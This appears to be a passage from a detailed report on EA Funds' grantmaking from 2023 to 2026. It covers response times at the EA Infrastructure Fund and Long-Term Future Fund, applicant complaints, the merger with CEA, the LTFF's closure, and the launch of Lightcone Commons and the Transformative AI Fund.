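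The EAIF was slightly faster. Zhang and colleagues reported a median response time of 27 days and a mean of 42 for June 2023 to March 2024. For grants the fund had paid, the median turnaround was 57 days and the mean 61. They did not define turnaround, which may include the time until payment, but 57 days is the more useful figure for someone who needed the money. The LTFF's report for roughly the same period has no response times, so it doesn't show whether that fund had become faster.

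In 2024 Parikh gave newer figures for all of EA Funds in the comments on *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, a post by a dissatisfied applicant. For people who had applied in the previous 90 days, the mean wait was 25 days and the median 20. One commenter objected that this sample leaves out anyone who has been waiting longer than 90 days, the cases applicants worry about most. The commenter suggested using applications at least three months old and publishing several percentiles and the share still unanswered, which would have been much more informative. Parikh checked open and closed applications separately and found differences of up to 10 days, but this does not address the missing older cases.

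Applicants also can't tell from an average when to start worrying. In *Uncommon career advice*, an AI safety applicant writes that they would rather expect an answer in 90 days and get it in 85 than expect it in 30 and get it in 35. If the median is 30 days, an applicant on day 35 doesn't know whether it is reasonable to send a reminder.

### Complaints and causes

*Lies and disrespect* describes an application for funding to provide mental health support. The applicant had stopped taking clients because they expected a grant. The responsible EAIF manager reached an initial decision four days before the applicant's deadline in November 2023 and made a final recommendation six days after the deadline. In January the fund turned down the original proposal because Parikh did not think it could show a clear public benefit, but offered to explore a different version. The applicant was still waiting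 almost five months after applying.

The manager apologised for being slow and unresponsive. Parikh also apologised, but maintained that the fund had only said when it aimed to decide and had made no firm promises. Both sides probably made mistakes. The applicant should not have given up income before the grant was final, but a fund that often supports first-time applicants should expect some of them to treat an encouraging email as a commitment.

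Other commenters described similar problems. One had waited four months for the LTFF and had trouble getting replies to emails. Another said the EAIF had asked for information that was already in a very short application. But respondents to EA Funds' anonymous feedback form gave its processing time an average of 4.58 out of 5. People chose whether to comment or fill in the form, so neither is a reliable measure of how common bad experiences were. Parikh thought that a few very slow applications made the overall experience much worse, which fits the gap between the mean and the median.

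Bergal had already apologised in August 2023 for the LTFF's unreliability and accepted a fair share of the blame. According to Bergal, part-time managers had trouble keeping track of deadlines, especially after the fund stopped using application rounds. FTX's collapse then brought more applications, made each decision harder, and left at least one manager overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath. Bergal had also become a bottleneck by assigning applications and reviewing most of them, particularly when managers were new.

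The fund's figures support this explanation. In mid-2023 it had nine managers and had been receiving about 90 applications a month, or 21 a week. If each manager worked the usual three to ten hours a week, together they had about 1.3 to 4.3 hours for each application, including interviews, votes and emails.

Bergal changed the application form to warn that the LTFF might miss an applicant's deadline and to recommend applying to other funders. Hiring more managers, hiring a full-time chair, or going back to fixed rounds might have helped. Bergal planned to work on hiring before stepping down, but thought a major restructuring was unlikely before then.

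## Changing rules and the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund, 2024 to 2026

The LTFF went back to fixed rounds in December 2024, three and a half years after dropping them. In *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, the fund set a deadline of 15 February 2025 and told applicants who met it to expect a decision by 31 March. It expected to pay out most of the money by the end of April. The managers wanted to give applicants a predictable date. They also wanted to reset the funding bar, because they thought there were more good projects than before and flexible funding for them was scarcer.

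Only people who applied on the last day could count on a reply within 44 days, and anyone who applied on 1 January could wait 89. The form stayed open after the deadline, but an application that arrived on 16 February would go into the next round, probably a few months later. The fund aimed to reply before 1 February to everyone who was already waiting when the rules changed, but it would defer most of the promising ones among them to the new round.

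Urgent applications could take a fast track, but the bar was substantially higher, and using it made sense only for a project that would lose much of its value by April. The link to the form broke more than once, and one commenter asked whether there was another way to reach the fast track.

### What the EAIF asked for

Around the same time, the EAIF had money and wanted more applications. Jamie Harris, one of its managers, wrote that the fund would be excited to support any strong project within its "principles-first" scope, which put effective altruism's general principles ahead of any single cause. The scope included research that compares causes, communities built around impartial and ambitious altruism, and tools or services that support either. Applicants did not have to be fully principles-first themselves. Harris also wrote that the fund would consider grants above $500,000 or below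 $10,000.

Harris wanted to know what existing projects had achieved. For new ones, the fund would look at the applicant's wider achievements and skills. Harris also named four areas where the fund wanted more proposals.

| Area | Harris's suggestions | Recent EAIF grants |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and integrity | Training in forming independent views, forecasting tools, better vetting of people | Five to ten rationality workshops in the Netherlands |
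| Effective altruism's reputation | Public relations, tests of different messages, support for good journalism | One person's exploration of eight community health projects, and little else |
| New sources of money | Approaching wealthy donors, local donors or particular professions | The first full-time employee of Giv Effektivt, a Danish fundraising organisation |
| Work that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had stopped supporting | Rationality programmes and outreach to people under 18 | None mentioned |

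The area in the second row was probably the best opening for a newcomer, since Harris said the fund had paid for "honestly not much" there and asked people to send requests.

A commenter who had left the movement doubted that training would fix groupthink. They argued that applicants would have a strong incentive to propose whatever was popular as long as a few funders with "a very high and unpredictable bar" controlled people's careers. Harris agreed that the suggested projects on reasoning would not help much with this, but thought more varied funding might. The commenter's own solution was to become financially independent first, which few applicants can do.

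Harris also wrote that the EAIF's decisions were much faster than before, typically taking six weeks or less. Harri Besceli, who joined the fund in 2024 and worked on it for about 20 hours a week, had made timely replies the main priority because the fund had struggled to reply on time. In May 2025 a fund manager guessed, in the comments on *EAIF is now more funding constrained*, that the median wait was around four weeks. The fund had measured a median of 27 days for 2023 and early 2024, so any improvement must have been mainly in the slowest cases.

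The EAIF had ample money for about half a year, but by then it no longer did. Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from some areas, and established organisations were asking the EAIF for funding. The EAIF gave $393,510 to one of them and $280,265 to Ark Philanthropy, a start-up that advises very rich donors. Ark's applicant said the fund's outreach had convinced her to apply. The EAIF had raised its bar only slightly, so a strong application still had a good chance.

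The EAIF was also making larger grants. In *Marginal funding at EAIF*, Besceli (2025) reported 40 grants totalling $1.4 million in 2024 and 34 totalling $2.4 million in 2025 up to late November. The mean grant doubled from $35,000 to about $71,000, though a few large grants could explain much of the rise. In 2024, effective altruism groups received 26 percent of the money and the "individual funding" category received 1 percent, or $9,000. Individuals could have received more than this, because a research salary, for example, could fall under another category.

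### Four disruptions in 2025

The first disruption was a limit on how long projects could last. By early 2025 the application page stated that neither fund could make grants ending after 31 August 2025. An LTFF applicant who received the money at the end of April would have had four months to spend it, which ruled out a year's stipend. Someone running a project with several grants asked whether they would have to return any money left in August.

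The LTFF then managed to lift the limit and confirmed that active projects could keep their balance. The form kept showing the old date for a while, which confused at least one more applicant. The EAIF kept its limit. The most likely cause of the limits was a legal reorganisation planned for that summer.

Effective Ventures, the charity that legally housed both EA Funds and CEA, was winding down. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025) explains why the two left it as one organisation, with a target date of 1 July. EA Funds made grants in many countries and had a turnover of at least $10 million, but it had only two full-time employees and relied heavily on Effective Ventures for operations, while CEA was already building finance, legal and operations teams.

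Fund managers would still choose the grants, and CEA would take over the legal checks. According to the announcement, projects competing with CEA's own programmes might find it harder to get money. CEA wrote that it did not want to protect its programmes from competition but could not entirely rule out bias among the grantmakers. Someone proposing a rival to CEA's conferences, for example, had good reason to approach another funder as well.

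The merger also stopped payments for two months. According to *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July* (2025), EA Funds would not process any request submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August, so someone who applied on 10 May had to wait at least 83 days for money. Applicants whose grants the managers had recommended by 1 June could still be paid before August if they completed due diligence by 10 June.

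Many readers could have taken this to mean that nobody would review applications during the summer. When one asked, a staff member explained that managers would keep evaluating applications and that only due diligence and payments would stop. An applicant might therefore get a favourable answer in June but no money until August. The staff member would not estimate the chance of hearing from the EAIF by mid-August.

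When payments resumed, the LTFF and the EAIF gave priority to American non-profits with 501(c)(3) status, the usual form of tax-exempt charity, and to charities registered in the UK. EA Funds announced this on its website in August 2025, citing "operational reasons" following the pause. Individuals and other organisations could still apply but had to "allow extra time". The Animal Welfare Fund was exempt.

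This was close to a reversal for the LTFF, which had mostly funded individuals and now gave them the lowest priority. The notice gave no estimate of the extra time to allow, and the same page still advertised grants "usually granted within 21 days", so a researcher deciding whether to leave a job could not have planned around either statement.

A January 2026 copy of EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* has no such notice and invites applications from "people, projects, non-profits and institutions" at any time.

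Loïc Watine became director of EA Funds that month. In *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* (April 2026), Watine admitted that some applicants "have waited too long for decisions", particularly where the funds were short of staff. To address this, Watine wanted each fund to have a full-time leader. The Animal Welfare Fund already had one, and its annual fundraising had grown from roughly $3 million to $10 million. EA Funds was also looking for a full-time leader for the LTFF, who would write a new strategy and probably rename the fund.

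### Why the LTFF closed

EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) dates both the LTFF's closure and the launch of its replacement to 11 August 2026. Parikh explained the reasons for the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, writing personally and noting that the other managers might disagree with parts of the account.

When the fund began in 2017, few others made grants for AI safety. By 2026 several funders had large programmes for technical research, career changes and policy, and wealthy employees of AI companies were expected to give billions more. Parikh thought the field had a greater need for people who could notice neglected ideas and act on them than for more hours spent evaluating applications. Full-time grantmakers were badly placed to do this, in Parikh's view, because they spent too little time on research or running organisations. The LTFF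 had relied on people who did such work for most of the week and made grants on the side, but those people now had other projects they considered more valuable.

This is hard to reconcile with Watine's plan for full-time leadership, but Parikh wanted better judgement about unusual ideas, while Watine wanted a fund that worked reliably. Parikh conceded that dedicated staff help greatly in getting through many small grants. Someone asking for $20,000 and an answer by next month would probably be better off with Watine's model, as long as the staff knew the field well enough to recognise a good proposal.

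Parikh's last reason was that some grants were legally difficult. Most LTFF grants were straightforward for CEA, but many of those Parikh was most excited about were not, such as grants to individuals, grants to for-profit companies and grants for work close to policy or advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed CEA to legal risk, and some grants also threatened its reputation. Over time, Parikh had begun to limit which applications to consider based on what CEA could easily handle. Parikh thought this was a reasonable choice for CEA but did not want to keep working that way.

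Some applicants may therefore have lost out because of their legal form or subject, even if the managers liked the project. Parikh described the issue as a personal preference that the new fund would not inherit, and noted that EA Funds and CEA were improving their procedures. This is too optimistic unless the procedures do improve, because the new fund is also part of CEA, and changing who recommends a grant to an individual does not make it legally simpler.

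### The remaining money and the pending applications

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and set aside about $0.9 million to start the new fund. Most of the $2.8 million was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, had just founded. Habryka put the LTFF's contribution to the first round at about $2 million, which would leave around $0.8 million for grants made as before.

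If an applicant had allowed the LTFF to share a pending application, the fund copied it to Lightcone Commons, and the applicant should have received an email and did not need to apply again. The LTFF also continued to consider live applications itself and promised to answer them either way. It might also pass promising ones to the new fund, again with permission, and would tell the applicant if it did. Applicants who had refused permission could still be funded by the LTFF but had to approach other funders themselves.

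Habryka was on both sides of the transfer to Lightcone Commons. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its fees, about $100,000 on $2 million. A reader welcomed this but pointed out a larger conflict in choosing who got grants, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was inevitable and acceptable if everyone recognised it. The same was true of the LTFF, so the move did not help applicants without connections or make things much worse for them.

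### How Lightcone Commons allocates money

Habryka explains in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that evaluators on the platform rank projects in the order they would fund them, and state how much each should get before the next becomes a better use of money. Funders can rank projects themselves, rank the evaluators whose judgement they trust, or do both. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

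Suppose one funder has $2 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the first funder pays about $66,700 and the second about $33,300. The second funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, and the project receives $150,000.

No funder or evaluator can veto a project, although Lightcone can decline to process a payment itself. The lack of a veto favours projects that divide opinion. At the LTFF, scores of 5, 1 and 1 averaged about 2.3, below a threshold of 2.5. On Lightcone Commons, the one enthusiast could fund the project if it ranked high enough that their money didn't run out first. A project that everyone considers fairly good but nobody ranks near the top may get nothing.

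Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The largest prospective funders were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, with about $5 million. The evaluators included Habryka and Parikh, who had also judged LTFF applications.

Applicants describe what they are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, and add some logistical details. They can edit the application after submission, which matters most for people whose LTFF applications Lightcone imported, since their plans may be months old. Lightcone's staff rate every application from one to five stars and run it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. The evaluators do not have to read everything, so a poor first rating could keep an application from being properly considered. One commenter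 asked how much this screening would affect where the money goes.

The first deadline was 23 August 2026, with recommendations due around 23 October and further rounds about every three months. A commenter calculated that applicants would wait two to five months. Habryka replied that after the first round the average wait would be closer to two months. He hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut the wait to two or three weeks. Some applicants may receive a direct grant within a week or two from a person with a budget for urgent cases. If the project later wins money in a round, the first part of that money repays the urgent budget.

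The LTFF's history is a reason to treat these plans cautiously. Habryka told applicants to expect payment within a month of the recommendations, but funders have two months to send the money, so two months is the safer assumption. Applicants do not need to be charities or live in the United States. It may be impossible to pay applicants in Russia and India, though Habryka agreed to look into an Indian researcher's suggestion to use a research contract instead of a grant.

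### The Transformative AI Fund

Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) full-time, and Parikh advises it. The fund is always open to applications and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000, rarely more than $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new project can apply.

Most of its grants are meant to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, through technical research, policy analysis, forecasting, advocacy or training. A minority will go to other questions about AI, such as whether digital minds could be sentient. The fund does not support biosecurity or nuclear work unless it involves AI. The LTFF's remit had covered pandemics, and its borderline examples included a plan to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A plan like that would now need a real connection to AI.

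The fund emphasises starting organisations more than the LTFF did. EA Funds argues that the field has built plenty of courses and fellowships but has done less to create places for their graduates to work, and that a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot happens. Someone seeking funding for six months of independent research is still eligible, but a founder with a small pilot fits the fund's stated purpose better.

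The fund started with only $0.9 million, enough for six grants of $150,000 or about 24 at the LTFF's recent mean of $38,000. It hoped to raise several times more, and its bar for grants will depend heavily on whether it succeeds.

The fund did not promise a response time at launch, and warned applicants that replies would be slower in the first few months. This was sensible given the LTFF's experience with its three-week target, but it leaves applicants without a date to plan around. The fund intended to publish figures in quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026. None appears to have come out by early December, so there is still no public record of its acceptance rate or response times.

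### The EAIF in December 2026

Nobody seems to have taken over the EAIF permanently. Watine began looking for a full-time head in April 2026, with applications due by 22 April. The *Opportunities Board* later listed the job again with a deadline of 11 August, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s job advert, *Head of the EA Infrastructure Fund*, was still on a recruitment site on 22 October. On 28 November, CEA's *Meet the team* named Watine as director of EA Funds and Lundin as head of TAIF, but listed nobody as head of the EAIF. Harris was by then leading CEA's online courses. Besceli may still manage the fund's grants, because an EA Funds page from May listed Harris and Besceli as managers, but part of that page was out of date.

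It is also unclear how actively the fund is considering applications. The last explicit statement that it was active came from Watine in April. On 15 November, its page still described a broad scope and, unlike the LTFF's, had no closure notice. The most recent payout report EA Funds listed there was from the second quarter of 2024, although in November 2025 Besceli had promised another within a few months.

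The fund's scope could soon change, as Watine called its future focus an open question and wanted the new head to decide which grants and applicants to favour. The new head will also run CEA's separate grants for professional local and national groups, so applicants who run such groups may eventually deal with one office instead of two.

No newer instructions specific to the EAIF seem to be public. Under the latest general terms, from January 2026, applying takes less than an hour and grants range from $1,000 to $500,000. The page with those terms still lists the LTFF as open, so its other details may also be out of date.
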